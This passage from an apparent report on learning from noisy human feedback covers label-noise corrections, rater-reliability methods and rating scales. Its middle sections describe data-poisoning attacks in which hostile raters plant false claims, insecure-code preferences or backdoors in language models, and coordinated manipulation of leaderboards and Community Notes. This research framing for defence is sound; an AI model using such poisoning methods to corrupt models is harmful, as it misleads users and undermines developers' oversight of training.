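They tested the methods by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped. A separate sentiment model supplied the true labels and scored the results from 0 to 1. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. Smoothing did help when they trained a reward model first and then used reinforcement learning. It raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87, while the unbiased loss raised it to 0.94. The task was unusually easy, since they had removed all pairs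 with similar scores.

Robust DPO increases DPO's gradient on every pair by a constant ε/(1 − 2ε), whether the label is right or wrong. Each wrong label therefore does more harm than in ordinary DPO, and the correction works only on average over many pairs. The gradient also never falls to zero, so a model that can memorise individual pairs could keep pushing the probabilities of the two answers apart.

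Results on ordinary preference data suggest that smoothing often isn't worth using. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) trained three models on UltraFeedback without adding any flipped labels and evaluated them on seven test sets. Conservative DPO, which smooths the labels, did worse than ordinary DPO in 18 of the 21 comparisons.

### Finding the wrong labels

Another approach is to look for individual wrong labels and remove them. Neural networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so many filters treat labels that still have a high loss early in training as suspect. But correct labels on difficult examples also have a high loss.

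In the flattery example, such a filter would make things worse. A quarter of raters give the flattering answer a thumbs down, and all of these labels are correct. A third of its thumbs up are wrong. But a model trained on these ratings predicts a thumbs up, so the filter would remove the thumbs down, which are the only evidence against the answer. KTO has a similar problem, since it gives less weight to labels that contradict what the policy has learned.

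Some recent methods reverse suspect labels instead of discarding them. Cho and colleagues first train a model with ordinary DPO, then check how closely each label matches the model's ranking of the two responses, compared with the other labels. If the label matches, it counts as it stands. If the model strongly ranks the responses the other way, most of the weight goes to the reversed label, and if it ranks them about equally, training treats the pair more like a tie. Across 57 combinations of model, training data and test, this method beat DPO 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

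*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. At 1 the label is fully trusted, at 0.5 it has no influence, and at 0 training reverses it. Most labels keep a weight of exactly 1, and only those that the model contradicts lose weight. With 10% to 30% of labels flipped in language-model training, ordinary DPO got steadily worse, while the weighted method held its win rate and even beat DPO trained on the unflipped labels. That last result suggests either that the original data already contained errors or that the weights help for some other reason.

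There is also a proven limit on how well any such method can detect flipped labels when each comparison has only one label. Suppose 73% of people prefer the first answer and the dataset records a vote for the second. The label could be flipped, or the vote could come from one of the 27% who prefer the second answer. If flips are as likely as correct labels, even a method given the true percentages will guess wrong 27% of the time. A method could identify every flip in a large dataset only if nearly everyone agreed on every pair. Ratings of style and tone are therefore especially hard to clean, because people's preferences differ.

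Reversing labels also carries the same risk as filtering them. If many users make the same mistake, these methods may reverse the correct labels.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested label flips whose probability depended on features of the answers, such as length. As the share of flips grew, prediction accuracy fell sharply for all existing methods. DPO was among the most sensitive, while conservative and robust DPO were moderately resilient. The paper's own method, which learns to predict from such features how likely each label is to be flipped, was consistently resilient. Luo and colleagues point out that its guarantee applies only if this model of the flips is correct, so a developer who models errors caused by length may miss errors caused by flattery.

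### Estimating the noise from a small clean set

Collecting some reliable labels is a more direct way to learn about errors that depend on content. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of clean labels, for example from experts or repeated annotation, to estimate separate false-down and false-up rates for each answer. It is designed for ratings of single answers, such as likes, rather than comparisons between answers.

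CleanRM works in two stages. It first trains a network to predict the two error rates from a prompt and its answer. The method uses these rates to convert each noisy label into an estimate of the true one, then matches noisy examples to clean examples with similar text. Training adjusts the network until the estimated labels agree as closely as possible with the matched clean labels. This matching technique is called optimal transport because it looks for the way to turn one collection of examples into the other with the least total change. In the second stage, a reward model trains on all the noisy labels with the unbiased loss, using each answer's own error rates.

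Pan and colleagues tested it on three public datasets, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They reduced the original scores to binary labels and treated these as correct. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others, with probabilities that depended on how another reward model scored each answer. They measured the result with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse.

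| Training | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected labels | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best competing method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Using a single error rate lost most of the benefit, which supports the argument that a global correction can't handle noise that depends on the content. CleanRM had the best R² and squared error on every dataset, but several other methods had a lower average absolute error.

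Correcting the reward model also led to safer answers from the model trained with it. Pan and colleagues used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, then tested it with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. On HarmBench, another language model judged 79% of Qwen3-8B's answers safe when it was trained with CleanRM, compared with 67% for the uncorrected reward model and 75% for the best competing method. On the FFT toxicity test, the figures were 52%, 29% and 44%, in the same order.

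The main difficulty for a chat product is getting clean labels of the right kind. CleanRM's theory assumes that the clean set includes both good and bad examples near every type of answer. If the set contains no flattering answers that users would reject after checking, the network cannot learn directly from it how often such answers get a thumbs up. The people who provide the clean labels must also judge by the standard the developer cares about, because asking more users for a quick reaction would reproduce the same errors.

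### What artificial flips can't show about users

Nearly all of this evidence comes from datasets in which researchers introduced the errors. This lets them measure exactly how much a method recovers, but it makes the problem easier because they know the noise rate and can choose settings to match. Yuan acknowledges that in real use the rate is unknown, and that feedback there arrives late and is biased towards some errors.

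Most experiments also flip labels regardless of content, so they can't produce a reversal like the one in the flattery example. The CleanRM and *When Human Preferences Flip* tests vary the error rate with the answer, but in patterns the researchers chose. A method that recovers from errors linked to length or to a reward model's score may not recover from the errors of users who trust confident mistakes. None of these experiments tests whether a correction works on thumbs ratings from a chat product.

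Labels assumed to be clean can also be wrong. Yuan used two language models to check samples of the original labels. The models flagged 12% and 14% of the sampled labels for bank messages, and 32% and 40% of those in a second dataset about emotions. An experiment that reports 10% noise may therefore contain more, and the extra errors may not be random.

Artificial label flips also happen at a fixed rate, while users' error rates can change as the model changes. Suppose an assistant initially gives the accurate and the flattering answer equally often. It gets 70.5% thumbs up, and its true approval rate is 60%. After training moves it to 90% flattering answers, thumbs up rise to 74.1%, while true approval falls to 52%. The chance that a bad answer gets a thumbs up rises from 35% to 47.5%, so error rates estimated before training are out of date.

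The developer could detect this by having 200 answers of each kind carefully checked. The estimated true approval would be about 20 points higher for the accurate answers, with a margin of error of 9 points. The developer would have to repeat the check after each round of training. The thumbs could still be used to rank answers of the same kind, as long as the thumbs' error rates are similar across those answers.

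## Can a few hostile raters change the model for everyone?

Some people give wrong ratings on purpose, for example to make an assistant disparage a competitor or repeat a political claim. A hostile rater can concentrate all their ratings on one subject, whereas random mistakes are spread across all subjects.

Suppose an assistant receives a million ratings, of which 100 concern a little-known water filter. Half of these are for an accurate answer and half for one that falsely calls the filter unsafe. A hostile group then adds 100 thumbs down to the accurate answer and 100 thumbs up to the false one.

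| Answer | Thumbs up from honest users | Thumbs up after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 45 of 50 (90%) | 45 of 150 (30%) |
| False | 10 of 50 (20%) | 110 of 150 (73%) |

The hostile ratings are 0.02% of all ratings but two-thirds of those about the filter. If the reward is the log-odds of a thumbs up, β is 1 and the reference model gives both answers equally often, they reduce the best policy's share of accurate answers from 97% to 13%. If 200 accidental taps were spread over the million ratings instead, probably none would affect the ratings about the filter.

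Extra ratings help only if they concern the same subject. The accurate answer regains its lead once the filter answers have about 290 honest ratings. If the mix of subjects stayed the same, the product would need 2.9 million ratings in total to get that many. The attack is also easier because so few people rate. At the 0.6% rating rate among Google's developers, it takes about 17,000 answers to collect 100 honest ratings.

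Even raters who aren't malicious can change the model for everyone. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that people may misreport their preferences to pull a model towards their own views. For example, someone who finds a balanced answer about gun control fair might still reject it, hoping for a more one-sided answer.

### False claims planted through ordinary feedback

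Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether someone with only a normal user's access could plant false claims in a model. Their simulated attacker could write prompts and vote on the answers, but couldn't write the answers or access the training system. They ran their main experiments on Zephyr-7B-beta and checked them on Qwen 2.5-7B, both with about 7 billion parameters. Of the 2,000 examples in the standard training set, 10% were hostile and the rest came from UltraFeedback, which stood in for ordinary users' feedback.

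Before KTO training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards, it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The trained model also picked insecure code over a secure equivalent in 53% of multiple-choice questions and wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only such scores would have missed the attack.

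The planted claims had much less effect when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% were hostile, it reverted to what it had learned before about the animal and the news. With 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, it repeated the planted content in 16% of answers.

The formula for the best policy may explain why code was easier to corrupt. Training multiplies an answer's odds, so the result depends on how likely the answer was at the start. With β = 1, a reward advantage of 3 multiplies the odds by 20. A bad coding habit that the model already shows 20% of the time would rise to 83%, while a claim it makes once in a million answers would rise to once in 50,000. A multiple-choice question supplies the claim as an option, so its low starting probability is much less of an obstacle.

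The effect was also weaker with DPO, at about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. These figures are far from KTO's, though Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' results comparable. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between preferring answers and writing them when 10% of DPO's training pairs were hostile. The models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of those pairs, but this carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts.

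These experiments show that votes can change what a model treats as true as well as its tone. They don't show how many votes it would take to change a commercial assistant. The ordinary feedback was simulated, the models were small, and the experiments didn't include a production pipeline's filters, additional reward signals and pre-release tests. A 10% share of hostile examples is also very high for a product with millions of raters.

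### Dilution is a weak defence

Hillel and colleagues tested that last point by varying the amount of ordinary feedback. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. They conclude that success depends mainly on the number of hostile examples, not their share. They attribute this to the hostile examples all shifting the model in the same direction, while feedback on other subjects does little to counter the shift. Honest ratings of the same financial questions should counter it more, as in the water filter example, but the experiment didn't include them.

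*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a stronger attacker, who can rewrite training examples at will. This attacker tries to plant a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger.

Adding clean data can even help such an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), some hostile examples had little or no effect alone but created a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The proposed explanation is that a model trained only on hostile examples links the odd behaviour to the whole task, whereas a model that also sees clean examples without that behaviour links it to the trigger. This was ordinary fine-tuning on example texts, and nobody has shown the same effect with thumbs.

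### Judging raters by their record

Developers faced hostile users before ChatGPT. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because trolls had led it to post offensive tweets (*Large Language Models as Search Engines*, 2025). In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta studied how to learn from users when some of them are trolls. They examined messages sent to BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. These figures don't cover how people rated the bot.

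To study wrong labels, the team simulated them. A small classifier learned to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 messages with labels from about 20 users, half of them trolls. One filter removed individual labels that disagreed with a model trained on other parts of the data. Another also removed every label from users who disagreed with the model too often. The table gives the final classifier's error rate, which was 4% when all users were honest:

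| Behaviour of the trolls | No filter | Filter labels | Filter users and labels | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Send only subtly unsafe messages and call them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

A user's rating history helps identify trolls because a single disagreement is weak evidence. Suppose 1% of raters are trolls, who disagree with the model 80% of the time, while honest raters disagree 10% of the time. After one disagreement, the chance that a rater is a troll is 7%. After eight disagreements in ten ratings, it is above 99.9%.

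In the last row of the table, the trolls concentrated on cases the model couldn't judge, and both filters made the classifier worse than no filter. This is the worrying result for chat ratings, because a false claim about an obscure subject could present the same problem.

Amazon researchers Wang, Lauriola and Moschitti (2023) tried similar methods on real ratings in *Accurate Training of Web-based Question Answering Systems with Feedback from Ranked Users*. They collected 16 million rated answers from a popular voice assistant, keeping only users who had rated at least four. They graded each user by how often the ratings agreed with a model trained to recognise correct answers, then had experts check samples of the ratings. The correlation between the ratings and the experts' judgments, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance, was 0.49 for a random sample, 0.73 for the top tenth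 of the ranking and 0.36 for the bottom tenth. A second method, which grouped similar questions and compared each user with the majority, separated good ratings from bad ones less well, with correlations of 0.53 at the top and 0.38 at the bottom.

Training on more reliable feedback produced a slightly better model. Without user feedback, the system ranked a correct answer first for 84.4% of test questions. This rose to 86.1% with all the feedback, 85.9% with a random tenth of it, and 87.0% with the most reliable tenth. Most of the gain therefore came from using feedback at all, and the main benefit of filtering for reliability was that a tenth of the data was enough.

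Wang and colleagues warn that their better method favours easy questions, which the grading model already understands. It also needs several ratings from each user, and many people rate only once or twice. A hostile rater who is honest about everything except one subject would get a good grade.

### Reliability weights and honest minorities

Instead of removing raters, a developer can give more weight to reliable ones. RE-PO, a method by Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), estimates the chance that each comparison is labelled correctly from the rater's reliability η and the chance p that the policy gives to the recorded preference:

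w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

If a rater with a reliability of 80% chooses an answer that the policy gives a 10% chance of being better, w, the estimated probability that the label is correct, is 31%. Training then gives that label 31% of the weight and the opposite label 69%. The rater's new reliability is the average of w over all their labels. RE-PO raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, by up to 7 percentage points. But the proof that RE-PO finds the raters' true reliability assumes that the policy already predicts the true preferences perfectly. If the policy is wrong about a subject, RE-PO gives less weight to the labels of raters who correct it.

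Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, go further and reverse the feedback of raters who are consistently wrong. Their model of rater k is

P(k prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(αₖ · (r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

where αₖ is positive for a trustworthy rater, near zero for a random one and negative for a hostile one. Changing the sign of every reward and every αₖ leaves all the probabilities the same, so the votes alone can't show which side is honest. The method assumes that the reliable raters outnumber the hostile ones, and in simulations where this was true it chose the right side about 99% of the time. The tests involved simulated robot control, not chat.

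Hostile raters can be the majority on a rare subject. Calculating reliability separately for each subject would then favour them, while a single score for all subjects favours anyone who behaves well on other subjects.

All of these methods can also mistake honest disagreement for bad faith. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested common filters on two sets of subjective ratings that included known spammers. The filters often removed dissenting raters instead of spammers, and worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of raters. Most spammers looked like ordinary raters, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer.

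*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 raters, with 80% in one group and 20% in another. As the groups disagreed on more items, standard methods still recovered the majority's views but lost more of the minority's. Estimating a separate correct label for each group recovered most of both groups' views, but required knowing each rater's group. For a chat company, that could mean collecting sensitive information about its users. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, argues that treating disagreement as noise is a choice about whose views count.

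### Making hostile ratings more expensive

Limits per user can be applied without judging who is honest. If only five ratings per account count on any one subject, an attacker would need 40 accounts instead of one to submit the 200 hostile ratings in the water filter example. The limit should have little effect on honest users, since few would rate the same subject more than five times.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, and found that about a thousand votes could change the ranking. Without defences, the attack would cost about $440. The researchers worked with the site's developers on logins, limits on activity and CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to stop automated voting. All three can also affect honest users. Logins may change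 how people use the site once they are no longer anonymous, CAPTCHAs interrupt them, and a limit set at the typical user's activity would restrict about half of honest users.

Anomaly detection looks for unusual voting patterns. On Chatbot Arena's data, it could catch attackers who voted at random whenever their target model wasn't involved, but not those who voted to match the public ranking. Publishing a slightly altered ranking exposed these attackers but made the leaderboard less accurate. In a chat product, a jump from 100 to 300 ratings about one water filter would be easy to see if the developer counted ratings by subject. But a product recall could cause the same jump, so someone would have to investigate.

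A developer could also require agreement between users who usually disagree. Community Notes, the system on X that adds users' corrections to posts, does this by modelling a rating as

average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's bias × note's bias)

A note gets a high helpfulness score if raters on both sides like it, and a high bias term if only one side does. X publishes a note only if its helpfulness score is high enough and its bias term is low enough.

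In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated raters. A coordinated group of 5% to 20% of raters, depending on how polarised the others were, could suppress nearly all the helpful notes it targeted. The system filters out unreliable raters by comparing them with the consensus, but the filter failed when about 12% of raters marked down every helpful note, because their ratings had shifted that consensus. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) adds that accounts can fake agreement across political lines.

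Requiring agreement also discards a lot of good material. X published only 8.3% of submitted notes, after an average delay of 26 hours. Agreement is even harder to establish for chat ratings, because users rarely see the same answer. The developer would have to group similar questions, and many rare subjects would never have enough independent raters. Ratings on those subjects would then have no effect on the model, so they couldn't improve its answers or make them worse.

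### Keeping thumbs away from facts

A developer can also limit what ratings change. Thumbs could influence tone, length and format, while the developer uses sources, experts or automatic tests to check whether claims are true and code is secure. This separation is difficult because one thumb applies to the whole answer, so a classifier trained on thumbs can learn to reward false claims even if the developer meant it to score only style.

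The drawback is that honest corrections are lost too, such as the reports of false answers that OpenAI used in training GPT-4. A compromise is to check factual answers that get a thumbs down, and to train only on the results of those checks. The 200 hostile ratings of the water filter would then waste a reviewer's time, but they wouldn't determine what the assistant says about the filter.

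## Does a five-point scale say more than a thumb?

Suppose 60% of users give one answer a 4 and the rest give it a 3, while 60% give a second answer a 5 and the rest give it a 1. If the developer turns scores of 4 and above into thumbs up, both answers get 60% thumbs up. The full scores show that users are more divided over the second answer and that its average is lower (3.4 against 3.6).

A five-point scale can record how strongly people feel about an answer. Its middle point also lets them rate an answer as neither good nor bad. With a thumb, they have to choose up or down, or leave the answer unrated.

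Few assistants let users choose from more than two ratings, though Claude Code's survey offers three. Most evidence about finer scales comes from research studies, whose participants rate far more answers than ordinary users do.

### The same opinion, a 3 and a 5

People turn an opinion into a score by comparing it with private cut-offs. Imagine a strict user and a generous user whose feelings about an answer can be measured from 0 to 10:

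| To give at least | The strict user must feel | The generous user must feel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 6 |

A strict user and a generous user can have the same opinion of an answer, but the strict user gives it a 3 and the generous user gives it a 5. If the developer counts ratings of 4 and above as good, that shared opinion produces one bad label and one good one.

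Each user has their own cut-off for how good a response must be to get a thumbs up. A five-point scale has four cut-offs instead of one, so users can differ in more ways. For example, some people avoid the ends of the scale, while others rarely use the middle.

Different cut-offs do limited harm if the same mix of people rates every answer. Suppose half the raters are strict and half are generous, and all of them feel a second answer is worth 5.5. The strict raters give it a 3 and the generous ones a 4, so it averages 3.5, while the first answer averages 4.0. The averages rank the two answers correctly. After thresholding, however, each answer counts as good for half the raters, so the difference is lost.

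The harm is greater when the mix of raters depends on the answer. If 70% of the first answer's raters are strict, perhaps because it is technical and attracts experts, its average falls to 3.6. If 70% of the second answer's raters are generous, its average rises to 3.7. The worse answer now has a slightly higher average, and 70% of its labels are good, compared with 30% for the better answer.

### Where the scores pile up

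For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded each slider position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. The 68,371 scores spread smoothly over most of the range, with spikes at 1, 50 and 100.

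The spike at 50 came from people who left the slider at its starting position. A middle score can mean that the answer was average or that the rater didn't bother to rate it, and there is no way to tell which from the score alone.

The scores also depended on the stage of the conversation. Participants first scored answers from up to four models. Most used a wide range, centred near the middle or slightly above it. They then continued with the model they had scored highest, which gave two similar answers at each turn, and their scores were higher and closer together. A developer who pooled all the scores might conclude that answers improved as conversations went on, when much of the rise came from dropping the models people liked less.

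Annotators in an older study gave mostly high scores. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected about 4,000 human scores from 1 to 7 for answers by Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. About 80% were above 4, and many were 7s. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored the same answers mostly 5 or 6 and gave a 7 less than 5% of the time, so the annotators and the model clearly used the 7 differently.

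One remedy is to normalise each person's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, as Kirk and colleagues did in one analysis of PRISM. This removes differences in strictness, but also real differences in the quality of the answers people received. Someone who scores three answers 3, 3 and 4 gets the same normalised scores as someone who gives 4, 4 and 5, even if the second person's answers were better. Normalising also requires several scores from each person. PRISM has about 45 per participant, but most users of a real product give few or none.

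### Training on scores of single answers

The simplest method is regression. Bansal and colleagues rescaled their seven-point scores to run from 0 to 1, then trained a reward model to minimise

(σ(f(x, y)) − score)²

where f is the model's output for prompt x and answer y. The squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the average score that similar answers get. Regression therefore treats the scores as evenly spaced numbers, so that moving from 2 to 3 counts as much as moving from 4 to 5.

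Ordinal regression assumes only that the scores have an order. It gives each answer a reward r and learns the cut-offs from the data:

P(score at most k) = σ(cₖ − r)

Five scores require four cut-offs, c₁ to c₄. Suppose these are −2, −1, 0.5 and 2, and an answer has a reward of 1. The chance that it scores 3 or lower is σ(−0.5), or 38%, and the chance that it scores 4 or lower is σ(1), or 73%. The chance that it scores exactly 4 is the difference, 35%. During training, the loss for each rating is the negative log of the probability the model assigned to the observed score.

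These cut-offs also show how regression can underrate differences between very good answers. Raising the reward from 1 to 2 increases the average score from 3.7 to 4.3, but raising it from 4 to 5 only increases the average from 4.8 to 4.9. If the developer uses the average score as the reward, the policy gains little from the second improvement. *WildReward* (2026) trains on four ordered levels of user feedback with ordinal regression, but uses the expected level as its reward, which again treats the levels as evenly spaced.

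Ordinal regression can also allow for strict and generous raters by adding a leniency term u for each person:

P(score at most k) = σ(cₖ − u − r)

A generous rater has a high u, so a 5 from that person raises the estimated reward less than a 5 from a strict rater. The average u has to be fixed, for example at zero, because raising everyone's leniency and lowering every reward by the same amount would fit the data equally well. With only one score per person, there is no way to separate a good answer from a generous rater. A single leniency term also can't describe someone who uses only the ends of the scale. That would require separate cut-offs for each person, which take even more scores to estimate.

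### How many thumbs is a score worth?

Under the ordinal formula, the log-odds that an answer scores above k are r − cₖ. If everyone shares the same cut-offs, cₖ cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the difference in their log-odds is the same wherever the developer draws the line between good and bad. Reducing the scores to good or bad then only slows learning, by an amount that can be calculated from the formula.

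The information in a rating measures how precisely it pins down r. For a thumb it is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a thumbs up. For a scale it is

Σ (change in P(score k) per unit of r)² / P(score k)

added up over all the scores. The number of ratings needed for a given precision is inversely proportional to this figure.

| Share of scores from 1 to 5 | Full score | Thumb for 4 and above | Thumb for 5 only |
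|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 2%, 3%, 5%, 30%, 60% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 90% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

When users spread evenly over the scale, a five-point rating is worth only 1.3 thumbs. Even a scale with infinitely many steps would reach only 0.33. For a good assistant that gets a 4 or 5 from 90% of users, as in the second row, a five-point rating is worth 2.8 thumbs. Nearly everyone presses thumbs up in that case, but the scale can still separate satisfied users from delighted ones.

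Most of the five-point scale's advantage comes from knowing who gave a 5. If the developer counts only 5 as good, the binary label keeps 95% of the information in the full score. When 90% of users give a 5, distinguishing among the four lower scores adds almost no information. A developer who has to reduce the scores to two categories should set the cutoff where it splits them most evenly, which may not be at 4.

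The choice of line also affects methods that compare approval with a fixed level. In the second row, average approval is 90% with the line at 4 and 60% with the line at 5, so KTO with equal weights would promote different answers depending on the line.

### Saying how much better one answer is

A graded comparison records which of two answers is better and by how much, for example "slightly better" or "significantly better". It avoids some of the trouble with strict and generous raters, because a strict rater will mark down both answers. But raters can still disagree about what "significantly" means.

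The usual Bradley-Terry loss ignores the grade. According to Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, developers have added it in three main ways. Write g for the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the other:

- Margin: −log σ(g − m), where Llama 2's developers tried m = 3 for "significantly better", falling to 0 for "negligibly better".
- Scaling: −m · log σ(g), where m runs from 3 down to 1.
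- Soft labels, which are label smoothing that varies with the grade: −p · log σ(g) − (1 − p) · log σ(−g), where p might be 0.95 for the strongest grade and 0.65 for the weakest.

The losses behave quite differently. This table shows how strongly each pushes the two rewards apart when the gap between them is already 2:

| Loss | "Significantly better" | "Slightly better" |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.12 | 0.12 |
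| Margin (3 and 1) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Scaling (3 and 1) | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Soft labels (0.95 and 0.75) | 0.07 | −0.13 |

The negative number means that soft labels narrow the gap between the rewards, because a gap of 2 is too large for an answer that is only slightly better. The other losses keep widening the gap.

Using the grade can also change which answer wins. Suppose 60% of people find the first answer slightly better and 40% find the second significantly better. Under ordinary Bradley-Terry, the first wins by 60% to 40%. With scaling, each strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one, so the second wins by 67% to 33%. That may be right if the minority really does care more, but they get the same extra weight if they simply tend to choose stronger words.

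Afsharrad and colleagues learn the spacing of the grades from the data instead of choosing m or p by hand. They use ordinal regression on the difference between the two rewards, with six cut-offs separating seven grades. Their most successful version uses symmetrical cut-offs, so that "much better" and "much worse" are equally far from a tie. They also penalise large cut-offs, because otherwise, once the model had sorted the training examples correctly, it could keep lowering the loss by scaling up all the rewards and cut-offs together.

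They tested this on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets in which people graded pairs of answers from −3 to +3. They trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each dataset and scored the resulting reward models on the benchmarks RewardBench and RM-Bench. The symmetrical method beat the best of the three hand-set losses in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. With Llama trained on HelpSteer2, for example, it averaged 84.3% on RewardBench, compared with 80.2% for the margin loss. With Mistral, scaling beat the symmetrical method by 80.0% to 77.9%. Each result comes from one training run, and some of the gaps are a fraction of a point, so ordinal regression looks like a sound default but not a clear winner.

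Ordinal regression had a larger advantage over ordinary Bradley-Terry, which ignores the grades. With Llama and HelpSteer2, ordinary Bradley-Terry ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly, while ordinal regression ranked 282 wrongly, or 35% fewer. The average reward gap in the wrongly ranked pairs also fell, from 3.83 to 0.50. Some of that fall may reflect a smaller reward scale, since the penalty on cut-offs keeps rewards small too.

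Predicting the grade itself was harder. On 448 unseen comparisons, the model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time. Fitting cut-offs to an already trained reward model gave the exact grade at most 16.1% of the time, so learning the cut-offs and the reward model together helped.

Afsharrad and colleagues also shifted labels up or down by one step to imitate raters who misjudge the strength of their preference. Even with every label shifted, the RewardBench average stayed at 84.6%. But the direction of each shift was random, so the errors tended to cancel out. The test doesn't show what happens when some raters always choose stronger labels than others, or do so for particular kinds of answer.

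### What finer grades add in theory

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical argument for finer comparisons. The paper treats each grade as a number between 0 and 1 and assumes that the average grade equals the share of people who prefer the first answer. Suppose that share is 80%. With only two labels, 80% of the labels are 1 and the rest are 0, which gives a variance of 0.16. If raters can also choose 0.5 for a tie, 60% of labels could be 1 and 40% could be 0.5. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06.

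When labels are less random, a model has less noise to fit. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, finer feedback never increases a standard measure of how easily a model can overfit. The result also holds for DPO.

They tested this with labels from a large reward model instead of people. It estimated how likely the first answer in each pair was to be better, and the researchers converted the estimate into labels with two, three or five levels. They then trained two smaller models, with five runs for each setting, and measured their accuracy on RewardBench:

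| Labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact estimate | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a tie brought most of the benefit, and going from three levels to five added less than a point. On new examples from the original dataset, all the settings were within about half a point of one another.

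A second experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the number of examples fixed. Training only on ties failed, since a model can fit them perfectly by giving every answer the same reward. With a quarter of the examples tied, accuracy on RewardBench was unchanged for Llama and 1.7 points higher for Gemma, and larger shares gave mixed results. Ties also made both models' predicted probabilities much more accurate, which is at least a reason not to discard them. Liu and colleagues note that Llama 3's developers collected four strengths of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the others.

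The simulated raters used the scale perfectly, but real raters can't know what share of the population agrees with them. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer, but chat users get no such instructions. If people with unusual tastes tend to choose the strongest grade, the average label no longer matches the share of people who prefer the answer, and the proof doesn't apply.

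### When scores and rankings disagree

Scores and direct comparisons often disagree about which of two answers is better, which suggests that they don't measure the same thing. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues collected both for 500 pairs of answers and found that they agreed in only 40.6% of cases. Unrelated judgements with the same proportions would have agreed in about 33%.

In most of the mismatches, which made up 45% of all pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods chose opposite winners in 14% of pairs. Annotators also disagree with one another when the method stays the same. On the ranking task, individual annotators matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when one side called a tie.

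The annotators' explanations suggest that they also focused on different qualities in the two tasks. In one example, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored each answer separately penalised the denser one for not following the instructions.

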